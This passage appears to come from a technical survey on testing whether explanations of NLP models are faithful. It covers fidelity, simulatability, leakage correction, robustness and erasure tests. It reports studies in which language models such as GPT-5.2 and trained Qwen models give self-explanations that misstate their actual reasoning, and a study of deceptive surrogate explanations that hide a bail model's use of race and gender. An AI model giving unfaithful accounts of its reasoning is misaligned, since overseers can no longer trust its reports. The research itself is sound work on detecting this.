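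Under the model assumption, most of these methods are unfaithful most of the time, and SmoothGrad is acceptable for one architecture. Another result makes that reading doubtful. When Ding and Koehn applied integrated gradients to the QRNN's student, the correlation between attributions for the original and changed sentences was 0.891, against 0.499 for the QRNN itself. The student's attributions also matched grammatical expectations more often. The highest-ranked person had the gender that fitted the prediction in 97.4% of the Winobias cases, against 76.8% for the QRNN. Since the method was the same in both runs, either the student computes its predictions in a more orderly way than the original, or integrated gradients works better on shallower networks. The low correlation between student and original is compatible with both.

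Ding and Koehn also varied the depth and width of small Transformers and found no clear trend. They advised evaluating a method on the exact model one intends to explain. This advice is sensible under either interpretation, and it limits how far an evaluator can rely on another paper's ranking of methods.

### Randomising the weights

The opposite comparison starts from two models that predict differently. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed creating such a pair by replacing a model's weights with random numbers. A variant is to train a model on data with shuffled labels. Lyu and colleagues consider the randomisation check more sensible than implementation invariance. It needs only the safer half of the model assumption, which is that models that predict differently must reason differently. An explanation that stays the same after randomisation therefore cannot be a full account of both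 models.

The method that always gave 0.35 to "tedious" and "overlong" scored perfectly when the evaluator compared models A and B. It would fail this check, because it would give the same numbers for a network with random weights. An evaluator who compares models that predict alike should therefore run this check too, since the comparison alone favours methods whose output doesn't depend on the model.

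The evaluator has to confirm that the predictions did change on the inputs in question, because a random network will sometimes give a similar score by chance. Testing many inputs is safer, since such a coincidence is unlikely to persist. The explanation also has to be detailed enough to show a difference. Suppose one model treats "tedious" as criticism and another treats it as praise. The rationale "tedious" would be correct for both, but an attribution with positive and negative numbers should change sign between them.

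Passing this test is little evidence of faithfulness by itself, because a method that assigned importance at random would produce a different explanation every time and pass easily. Lyu and colleagues point out that all tests of this type check necessary conditions, so they can disprove faithfulness but not establish it.

### What a seed baseline supports

Retraining with new seeds is useful even to an evaluator who rejects the model assumption, because it separates two claims that people often conflate when reporting explanations. The first is that this model, with its particular weights, relied on *tedious*, and the second is that the training data and architecture generally produce models that rely on it. If attributions vary from seed to seed, they refute the second claim as a general statement, to the extent that the method can be trusted. The first claim could still be true, since models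 A and B could have come from two seeds.

To obtain the baseline, the evaluator retrains the model several times and measures how far each new model's explanations are from the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models for this. Retrained models will disagree on some inputs, so the comparison should use only inputs on which the models' scores are close, and the report should state how close. It also helps to compare each class separately. With the diabetes notes, an average over both classes would have hidden the large variation in one of them.

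Suppose the median divergence in attention between models trained from different seeds is 0.10, and an adversarial model reaches 0.40 with nearly the same predictions. Then ordinary training tends to produce similar attention, and the adversarial pattern was found only by searching for it. The tester can report that the predictions do not determine the attention weights. If the seeds already differ by 0.40, the adversarial model adds nothing to what retraining had shown, and presenting a heat map from a single model as typical of the task claims too much. Testing whether the heat map accurately describes the model it came from requires intervening on that model or using the explanation to predict its behavior.

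## Predicting the model's decisions from its explanation

Someone who knows how a model decides should be able to predict its decisions, and evaluators use this to test explanations. If the explanation is itself a model, such as a rule list, they run it and measure its fidelity. If it cannot make decisions, they measure its simulatability by showing it to a person or a second model, called the simulator, that tries to predict the original model's decisions.

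### What a fidelity score supports

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model make the same decision. The evaluator should measure it on inputs that were not used to build the surrogate. Disagreement is evidence against the surrogate under the safe half of the model assumption, which says that models that reason the same way make the same decisions. Agreement is evidence for the surrogate only under the contested half, which says that models that make the same decisions reason the same way.

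Suppose a classifier labels comments toxic if they contain an identity term, such as "gay" or "Muslim". A surrogate labels them toxic if they contain a swear word. The evaluator has 1,000 comments (the numbers are invented):

| The comment contains | Comments | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| an identity term and a swear word | 300 | toxic | toxic |
| neither | 650 | not toxic | not toxic |
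| only an identity term | 30 | toxic | not toxic |
| only a swear word | 20 | not toxic | toxic |

The surrogate's fidelity is 95%, compared with 67% for a rule that always answers "not toxic". However, both cues lead to the same decision on 950 comments, so agreement there cannot show which cue the classifier uses. On the 50 comments where the cues lead to different decisions, the surrogate's fidelity is 0%.

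The evaluator should measure agreement on comments where rival accounts of the model predict different decisions. To find them, the evaluator writes the rival account as a second rule, runs both rules on a large collection of comments, and keeps those on which the rules differ. The classifier's decisions can distinguish between the rules only on these comments. A random sample is a poor substitute because 50 comments drawn at random have about an 8% chance of including none of them. If the collection has too few, the evaluator can write some, such as "my neighbour is gay and bakes excellent bread", but they should resemble real comments.

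An evaluator with no rival explanation in mind can start with the comments on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree. All 30 comments that only the classifier calls toxic contain an identity term, which a reader would probably notice. A surrogate that also matched the classifier on the 50 comments would have outperformed this rival, but a third cue might still explain the decisions equally well.

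### Misleading surrogates with high fidelity

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves with a small example that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model and still explain it wrongly. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. The model answers 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate answers 1 if x₁ ≥ 0. They agree on every input that occurs, but the surrogate uses x₁, which the model never uses. If the model ought not to use x₂, the surrogate hides the fact that it does.

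Lakkaraju and Bastani built such surrogates for bail decisions, using records of about 32,000 American defendants with 37 features each. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use. The students most often wanted prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court, and most often rejected race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a rule-based classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. Because they knew the classifier's rules, they could compare every surrogate with them.

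In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three surrogates, along with its fidelity. The study tested whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the desired features | 98.9% | 10% |
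| Surrogate with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the desired features, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is hard to attribute to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations were correlational and not causal. The three fidelities were too close for anyone to notice a problem from them. A list of the 1.8% of test defendants on whom the explanation and the model disagreed (roughly 140 of some 8,000), sorted by race and gender, might have helped.

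### Consistency, sufficiency and the test data

Rationales and attributions make no decisions, so they have no fidelity in this sense. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that cover them too. For a model f and an explanation method e, with x′ drawn at random from the test data:

consistency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

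sufficiency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′)

Averaging over all x gives a value for the whole method. Suppose the method explains a negative review with the rationale "tedious", and the positive review "never tedious, always fun" with "fun". The second review lowers the sufficiency of "tedious", because it contains that word and the model gives it a different label. It does not affect consistency, because its rationale is "fun".

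When the surrogate is a decision tree, the two measures are equal. The explanation of an input is its path through the tree, and both measures give the chance that two random inputs on the same path get the same decision from the model. The swear-word rule has two paths. The classifier calls 300 of the 320 comments with a swear word toxic, and 650 of the 680 without one not toxic. Consistency is therefore 0.905, below the fidelity of 0.95. Like fidelity, it does not show whether the classifier uses the identity terms.

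All of these values depend on the test data. If the same classifier and surrogate were used on a forum where 400 of 1,000 comments mentioned a group without swearing, fidelity could not exceed 60%. Dasgupta and colleagues note that earlier work had observed this dependence for surrogates, and argue that it holds for any method that explains individual decisions. They divided census records into two populations with different shares of high earners. Anchors, a method that explains a decision by a rule covering similar inputs, had the highest consistency in one population, at 0.934, while SHAP had the highest in the other, at 0.885. A published value therefore needs to come with a description of the test inputs, and the test needs to be repeated for any new population.

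Estimating the measures also requires explanations to recur. A method that highlights every word of a review gives each review its own explanation, so there is nothing to compare. Its consistency is 1 by definition, but Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator returns 0 because it scores any explanation that occurs only once as 0. They prove that if all explanations are distinct, no finite sample can distinguish a method with a consistency of 1 from one with 0.5. Coarser explanations recur more often, but the estimate then depends on how they are coarsened. For SHAP on the census records, it was 0.02 with the original numbers, 0.95 after coarse rounding, and 0.15 for the ranking of the features alone.

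SHAP's true consistency is perfect because its numbers add up to the model's score minus a constant, so anyone who knows the constant can recover the score by addition. But the same would be true of a method that assigned the whole sum to the first word of every text. Recovering a decision from an explanation is therefore not enough to show that the explanation describes the model's reasoning, even when a simulator recovers the decision.

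### Guessing with and without the explanation

The guessing task has two versions, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the simulator sees an input and the explanation and guesses the model's decision on that input. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator also sees the model's decision on that input and guesses its decision on a changed input.

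Either way, the evaluator also needs guesses made without the explanation. If simulators guess 85% of the decisions correctly from the inputs alone and 86% with the explanation, the explanation has added one percentage point. The evaluator then applies the model assumption much as in a fidelity test. If the explanation leads careful simulators to a wrong guess, the reasoning they took from it would have produced a different decision, and the safe half of the assumption is enough to count this against the explanation. Counting an improvement in its favour requires the contested half. If the guesses stay the same, the result is ambiguous, because the simulators may have had little left to learn. Hong and Roth (2026) gave this test to both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and they also caution that a small gain may only reflect high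 initial accuracy.

### Explanations that give the answer away

In forward simulation, the easiest way for an explanation to help a simulator is to state the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this label leakage. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. The model chose "exhaustion" and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A simulator can identify the model's choice from this sentence without reading the question, regardless of why the model made that choice.

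Leakage alone does not make an explanation bad. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on such common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), works as follows:

1. A simulator guesses the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
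2. An explanation counts as leaking if the guess from the explanation alone is right.
3. Within the leaking group and within the non-leaking group, the evaluator subtracts the accuracy with the input alone from the accuracy with both.
4. LAS is the plain average of the two differences, however large the groups are.

If 900 leaking explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 98%, and 100 non-leaking ones lower it from 60% to 50%, the overall gain is 24.2 points, but LAS is (28 − 10)/2 = 9 points.

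Hase and colleagues applied the measure to several ways of training T5, a general-purpose language model, to answer questions and explain the answers. Another T5 model acted as the simulator. These are the results for the common-sense questions, where the first row concerns people's explanations of their own answers:

| Source of the explanation | Simulator's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.11% | 14.73 |
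| Separate model, one explanation for each possible answer | 88.53% | 10.32 |
| Separate model, working from the question only | 82.21% | 3.76 |
| The answering model, given its answer | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| The answering model, working from the question only | 81.05% | −7.07 |

The answering model's explanations of its own answer rank first in the table by accuracy, but their benefit is indistinguishable from zero after the correction.

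LAS reduces the effect of leakage but does not eliminate it. In the leaking group, a simulator that can read the answer off the explanation will show a gain wherever the input alone was not enough, so part of that gain still comes from the leak. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that very frequent leakage may also make the averaging ineffective. If 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%, and if all of them leak, the score is undefined.

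The division into groups is also only as reliable as the simulator. When three of the researchers acted as the simulator for 600 examples, they found leaks in 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classified as non-leaking. The rank correlation between the human and T5 results was 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the effect of the explanation on single examples.

### What the simulator brings to the test

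People often guess what a model will answer by working out their own answer. Most people would wrongly guess that the toxicity classifier labels the comment about the neighbour's bread as not toxic, and an explanation that mentions swear words would reinforce the mistake. On comments that the classifier labels sensibly, they would guess correctly with any explanation or none. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human-provided correct answers in faithfulness tests, because beliefs about what a model should do bias the test towards plausibility. A human simulator can introduce the same beliefs unnoticed. Evaluators can limit this effect by asking explicitly for the model's answer, including enough of the model's mistakes, and reporting the gain on those mistakes separately.

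When a second model is used as the simulator, its own biases affect its predictions. Hase and colleagues found that people were better at predicting people's answers, while T5 was better at predicting models' answers, with an average difference of 12.83 percentage points. A poor result can therefore come from a mismatch between the simulator and the model it predicts rather than from a defect in the explanation.

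### Recent results for language models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the most favourable recent results, for self-explanations by 18 language models. The tasks were yes-or-no judgements on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease. In each of 7,000 pairs, the second case came from the real data, usually a patient or employee who differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case. They always saw the answer to the first, so an explanation that merely repeated it gave them nothing new. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

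normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An increase in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a normalised gain of 30%. Normalised gains for the 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Average gains by dataset ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

To test how much of this gain depends on the model explaining itself, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. The original explanations were better in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes still produced most of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the process they were explaining. Most of the benefit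 therefore seems to come from information that a capable outsider can infer from the question and the answer.

In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, although the principle would have led to inaction both times. Judging the explanation unfaithful therefore requires only the safe half of the prediction assumption, that the same reasoning leads to the same decision, though the model might simply answer inconsistently when asked twice.

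In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained a less favourable result with open-ended prompts. They used an AI agent to find unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and to test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Simulators then had to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. The agent had considered the ineffective edits promising, so the test concentrated on cases with competing plausible accounts.

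Five simulators of varying strength made these judgements for two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The models' ordinary self-explanations did not improve the judgements over those made from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the models to explain their behaviour. The trained models confidently named specific edits but were often wrong. Their explanations still helped weak simulators, but strong simulators judged less accurately with them than with the transcript alone. An evaluator who had used just one simulator could have reported either a benefit or a harm, depending on the simulator's strength.

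Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the contrast with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* may come from the tasks, since judgements on tabular data differ from odd mistakes in open conversation. Their choice of unexpected behaviour probably matters too, because an outsider can infer less of it from general knowledge. Evaluators can check both influences by reporting the gain separately for each simulator and adding a control group given another model's explanation of the same answer.

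## Comparing explanations of similar inputs

A robustness test compares explanations of similar inputs on which the model makes the same decision, so it needs no surrogate or simulator. A large difference between the explanations is evidence against the explanation method only if similar decisions come from similar reasoning, which is the contested half of the prediction assumption.

### Running the test

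For each input in a sample, the evaluator does the following:

1. Explain the model's decision on the original input.
2. Make many slightly altered versions, for example by adding noise to an image or replacing a word with a synonym.
3. Discard the versions on which the decision changes.
4. Explain the same output for the remaining versions, with the same settings.
5. Record the average and the largest change in the explanation.

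Some methods rely on random samples, so their results vary slightly even when the input is unchanged. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the scores of randomly altered copies of the input. The evaluator can run such a method several times on the same input and report the variation as a baseline. Alternatively, the evaluator can hold the random choices constant, as *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) did for an image model.

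To make results comparable, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

This is the local Lipschitz ratio, where e(x) is the list of attributions for input x and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. A value of 5 means that, in the worst case, the explanation moved five times as far as the input. No value is ideal in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the ratio only to compare methods.

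The evaluator usually has to search for the maximum, and a search can miss the worst case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because those methods are slow. Even with the smaller search, methods like these, which alter the input, were less stable in their tests than gradient-based ones. In one example, a network classified two almost indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff as that breed with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the heat maps were very different.

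The formula does not require the decision to stay the same, so the evaluator has to add that condition. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* points out that without it, favouring a low ratio rewards explanations that ignore every small change, including changes that alter the prediction. The survey also describes an alternative, the average change over random alterations. A few extreme cases cannot determine the average, and random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of it.

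### The larger of two numbers

Correct explanations can have a very high Lipschitz ratio. Consider a model that returns the larger of two numbers, with the gradient as the explanation:

| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) |

Both gradients are correct. At (1.00, 0.99), raising the first number by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005, while raising the second by 0.005 changes nothing. At (0.99, 1.00), the reverse is true. The inputs are √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014 apart and the explanations are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the ratio is 100. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 in both inputs raises the ratio to 1,000. So no cut-off for the ratio could separate faithful methods from unfaithful ones.

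A method that always answered (0.5, 0.5) would have a ratio of 0 and be wrong about both inputs. SmoothGrad with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 comes close to this answer. It gives about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), and the ratio falls to about 5.6. These explanations correctly describe the average gradient around each input, but they don't show that one of the input's two numbers has no influence at the input itself. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the ratio has an upper bound for SmoothGrad and for a variant of LIME, and that the bound falls as the noise increases. A low ratio may therefore reflect how much a method averages rather than how well it describes the model.

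The model arguably reasons in the same way both times, because it always picks the larger number. On that description the prediction assumption holds, but corollary 2 still gives the wrong result. An attribution shows which number determined the output, and that differs between the two inputs. Something similar could happen in text if a model based its prediction for a review on the harshest word. In "a dull, tedious film", replacing one adjective with a slightly milder synonym could shift all the importance to the other.

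### The constant-shift test compares two networks

Jacovi and Goldberg list the constant-shift test under the prediction assumption, as if it compared two inputs to one model. In fact it uses two networks. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built another network with the same weights but different constants in its first layer:

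b₂ = b₁ − w · m

where b₁ and b₂ are a neuron's constants in the two networks, w is its list of weights and m is the shift. The new constant cancels the shift exactly, so every neuron has the same value in both networks. The evaluator knows that the calculations match and does not have to infer it from the matching predictions. This makes the test's premise much safer than that of an ordinary robustness test.

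A network with two pixels is enough to show how a method can fail. The table describes the same picture, one white pixel and one black pixel, in both codings:

| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ + 3 |
| Picture | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Value of the score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

Plain gradients pass the test because they depend only on what the shift leaves unchanged. When the gradient is multiplied by the input, the shift moves all the importance from the white pixel to the black one. Integrated gradients with a starting point of zero gives the same two attributions here, but zero means black in the original coding and white in the shifted one. The first attribution explains why the picture scores 2 more than an all-black picture, and the second explains why it scores 1 less than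 an all-white one. Each is correct for its own comparison, but it is a mistake to present them as answers to the same question.

Kindermans and colleagues found that integrated gradients passes if the starting point is the darkest pixel value in the data. When they shifted the pixels in a checkerboard pattern instead, the checkerboard appeared in the method's heat maps for every starting point they tried. A report that uses integrated gradients should therefore name the starting point. Naming it matters even more for text, where nobody can judge by eye whether a list of numbers represents an empty input.

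### Replacing words with synonyms

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends the robustness test to text with an algorithm called ExplainFooler. The algorithm first deletes each word separately to find which ones most affect the model's prediction. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 close synonyms, allowing only those that are the same part of speech and keep the sentence's overall meaning similar. Among the versions that leave the predicted label unchanged, it selects the one whose explanation differs most from the original explanation. It then moves on to the next word, changing at most half the words in the text.

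The table shows the average rank correlation between the original and new integrated gradients attributions on 500 sentences from SST, the film-review dataset. DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERT are transformers. Sinha and colleagues had trained BERT on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model change its label.

| Model | Share of words changed | Random choice of version | Most different explanation |
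|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | up to 10% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| DistilBERT | 40–50% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa | up to 10% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 40–50% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | up to 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 40–50% | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The random column better shows what happens when somebody simply rewords a sentence. The other column shows what an adversary who can run the model and the explanation method could achieve. Sinha and colleagues set negative correlations to 0, so the averages understate how often a ranking was reversed.

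One of their examples is the review "a sometimes tedious film", this time with measured scores:

| Review | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 |
| a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 |
| a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 |
| a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 |

All four versions have the same label, so all four pass the filter in step 3. But for one version the model gives "negative" a probability of only 0.57, which is close to undecided, so its explanation would be expected to change. Checking the scores as well as the labels would remove that version, but not "a sometimes exasperating film", which accounts for most of the measured shift in the explanation although the score fell by only 0.01.

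### When the reasoning really does change

Ju and colleagues tested whether such attacks can change the model's reasoning. To avoid relying on any explanation method, they built a model in two parts. A selector picks some of the words, and a classifier makes its prediction from those words alone. If the selected words change, the prediction is based on different information.

They let the selector pick about 20% of the words in SST reviews, and the model reached 85.6% accuracy. They then replaced words with synonyms, as in an ordinary attack, but searched for the version that changed the selection most while keeping the label the same. They measured the overlap between the old and new selections as F1, which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with no words in common. A synonym counted as the same word as the one it replaced.

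| | 10% of words changed | 20% of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Reviews with no shared word | 31.8% | 50.5% |

The overlap was higher, at 0.37 to 0.52, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the selector could keep 40% of the words.

In the cases with no shared word, an unchanged rationale would have been wrong, so the experiment refutes corollary 2 as a general rule. It shows little about how often ordinary rewording changes a model's reasoning, because the attack searched for the worst case and Ju and colleagues report no random replacements for comparison. In ExplainFooler's results, the search accounted for a substantial part of the change.

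The selector also makes abrupt changes more likely. It can keep only 20% of the words, which is about one word of a five-word review. If two words are almost equally useful, a small change can replace the whole selection, much as the gradient jumped from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An ordinary transformer reads every word at once and may gradually change how much it relies on each. The experiment does not show that the models Sinha and colleagues attacked changed their reasoning to the same extent.

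### What counts as similar

The same label for two inputs is weak evidence that the model reasoned about them in the same way, because its whole calculation ends in one of only a few labels. Ju and colleagues note that with only two labels, even a model that reasoned at random would give two inputs the same label half the time. An attack can also try hundreds of versions of an input until it finds one that keeps the label and changes the explanation.

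Similarity between inputs is also hard to define for text. An evaluator can make the noise added to an image smaller and smaller, but no word is halfway between "tedious" and "exasperating". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider robustness measures difficult to apply in language processing. When inputs cannot change gradually, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest comparing only real examples that are close together. They did this for about 600 records of criminal defendants, but a collection of reviews may contain very few near-duplicates.

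The Lipschitz ratio also needs a number for the distance between two texts. Suppose an attribution moves by 0.6 when one word of a four-word review changes. The ratio is 0.6 if the distance is the number of changed words, 2.4 if it is the share of changed words, and 3 if it is the distance between the two reviews' embeddings and they are 0.2 apart. These distances may not match what the explained model treats as similar. For example, adding "not" changes one word but may reverse the meaning.

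Synonyms reduce this problem, but they can make a text less natural. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. For DistilBERT, the versions that ExplainFooler selected had an average perplexity of 287, compared with 131 for the original sentences. Some of the instability may therefore come from odd wording, so an evaluator should read a sample of the altered texts before drawing conclusions about the explanation method.

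### Different decisions, similar explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg also require dissimilar decisions to have dissimilar explanations. This requirement fails near a decision boundary, where a tiny difference in the score changes the label. Suppose a model's score for "negative" starts at 0.10, rises by 0.41 for "tedious" and falls by 0.02 for "movie". The model labels "a tedious film" negative with a score of 0.51 and "a tedious movie" positive with a score of 0.49. The attributions for the two scores are almost identical, and both are correct.

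Many tools explain whichever label the model chose. For "a tedious movie" they would explain "positive", and the score for "tedious" would change from 0.41 to −0.41. The explanations would look very different only because the tool had switched to explaining another output.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, state both requirements formally. They relax the one for different cases because different inputs can sometimes have the same explanation:

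P(distance between explanations < Δ, given that the distance between cases > ε) < λ

A case here is an input together with its output, and Δ, ε and λ are limits that the evaluator sets. These limits allow a few exceptions, but an evaluator who samples mainly near the decision boundary will find many. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) tests whether explanations change when an attack changes the model's prediction. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips produces cases near the boundary. Requiring a large change in the score, say from 0.95 to 0.05, makes the test fairer. Schuster and Boge mention an example from Cynthia Rudin in which very similar heat maps accompanied radically different predictions. Such maps are at best incomplete, since they do not show why the predictions differ.

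### Repairs and their costs

The easiest fix is a stricter filter in step 3. The evaluator keeps only pairs in which both inputs get nearly the same probability for each label, and reports how many pairs remain. For confident models, it is better to compare log-odds, because a rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 seems negligible but roughly doubles the odds. However, no filter on outputs could have excluded the pair from the model that returns the larger of two numbers, because its outputs were identical.

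Someone with access to the model's files can also compare its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. If two inputs produce nearly identical representations from an early layer onwards, the model's calculations for them are unlikely to differ much. In the constant-shift test, the representations are exactly identical. For ordinary inputs, the evaluator must choose a layer and a threshold for similarity, and a strict threshold may leave few pairs to compare. Even nearly identical representations can fall on opposite sides of a point where the model switches from relying on one input feature to relying on another.

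Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models that resist adversarial attacks, because such models should treat similar texts alike. But the results may not apply to the model actually in use. Adversarial training usually teaches a model to give the same label when its input is altered, and the model may still reach that label in a different way. The adversarially trained BERT in the table above had less stable explanations than the other two models, but Sinha and colleagues did not report an ordinarily trained BERT, so the difference may come from the architecture. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training image models against misleading shortcuts did not reliably make explanations more accurate about the effects of altering the image. One training objective made the models more robust but the explanations less accurate.

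Ju and colleagues also suggest dropping low-confidence predictions, arguing that a model's reasoning becomes more random as it becomes less certain. This filter is easy to apply, but it removes the borderline decisions that people may most want explained. High confidence also does not guarantee stable explanations. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 after four replacements, but its explanations changed about as much as DistilBERT's.

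An evaluator can also check whether a change in the explanation matches a change in the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) does this for pairs of models. If two models have different top features, it checks whether each model is more sensitive to its own top feature. An evaluator can apply the same check to two inputs. In the example with two numbers, lowering the first by 0.005 changes the output at (1.00, 0.99) but not at (0.99, 1.00), so the different gradients reflect a real difference in how the model responds. For text, the evaluator would have to delete or replace words, so the check would also rely on the assumptions of erasure tests.

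### Stability as a requirement for users

Researchers have not settled whether robustness is part of faithfulness. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) added sensitivity and stability to the definition of faithfulness, and found that methods performed inconsistently across the criteria. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites this work in arguing that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. But a study that counts stability as part of faithfulness cannot provide independent evidence that stable explanations describe the model better. The eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues rewrote all check one explanation against the model's scores, and none compares the explanations of two inputs.

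Schuster and Boge go further and argue that explanations that fail their robustness criteria cannot be considered reliable. The two gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a counterexample if "reliable" means accurate about the model. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that their study is purely conceptual and that researchers still have to find out how strongly robustness correlates with correct explanations.

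Robustness is easier to defend as something users need. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish tracing an output back to its inputs, as a developer does when debugging, from understanding both the model and the phenomenon it predicts. A developer may want to see every influence, including background noise that matters for one image but not the next. Someone who wants to learn from the model needs the influences that persist across similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that explanations for this purpose may even have to be more robust than the model itself.

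People also apply explanations beyond the original case. Suppose a lender's model uses the larger of two risk scores, one for debt and one for missed payments. A rejected applicant whose debt score is slightly higher learns that debt was decisive and reduces it, but is rejected again because of the missed payments. The first explanation was correct, but it held only over a very small range of inputs. A robustness test can measure that range, and the lender could use the result to warn the applicant that missed payments were almost as important. This use of the test does not depend on the prediction assumption, because it does not involve judging the explanation unfaithful.

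## Deleting words and adding up their importance

An erasure test checks whether deleting a word that an explanation marks as important lowers the model's score, whereas a robustness test discards the altered texts on which the model changes its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg classify all erasure tests under the linearity assumption, but some depend on it less than others. Some require the contributions of words to add up exactly, while others measure the effect of deleting a whole set of words and need additivity only if that effect is divided among the words.

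### Six measures based on deletion

In the formulas below, s(x) is the score for the full text x, x∖S is the text without the words in S, and x_S is the text with only those words. All scores are for the label the model predicted for the full text.

Leave-one-out deletes a single word i and records the fall in the score:

LOO(i) = s(x) − s(x∖{i})

The evaluator does this for each word in turn, so a text of 20 words takes 21 runs of the model. The 0.30 for "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film" is a leave-one-out value.

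Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to a rationale R. The evaluator deletes the rationale for one and everything else for the other:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score falls when the rationale is removed. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the score stays high with the rationale alone.

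The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) tests a ranking of words. The evaluator deletes the highest-ranked word and records the fall, then deletes the next one as well, and continues up to K words. The result is the average fall from the original score:

AOPC = (1/K) · Σ [s(x) − s(x∖S_k)], for k = 1, …, K

Here S_k contains the k highest-ranked words. A high value means that the score fell early. An evaluator can choose other set sizes or weights but must use the same ones for all the explanations compared. A reversed version starts with an empty text and adds the highest-ranked words first.

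Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test the numbers in an attribution. For both, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw many random sets of words S.
2. Delete each set and record the fall in the score, s(x) − s(x∖S).
3. Add up the attributions φᵢ of the deleted words.
4. Compare the sums with the falls.

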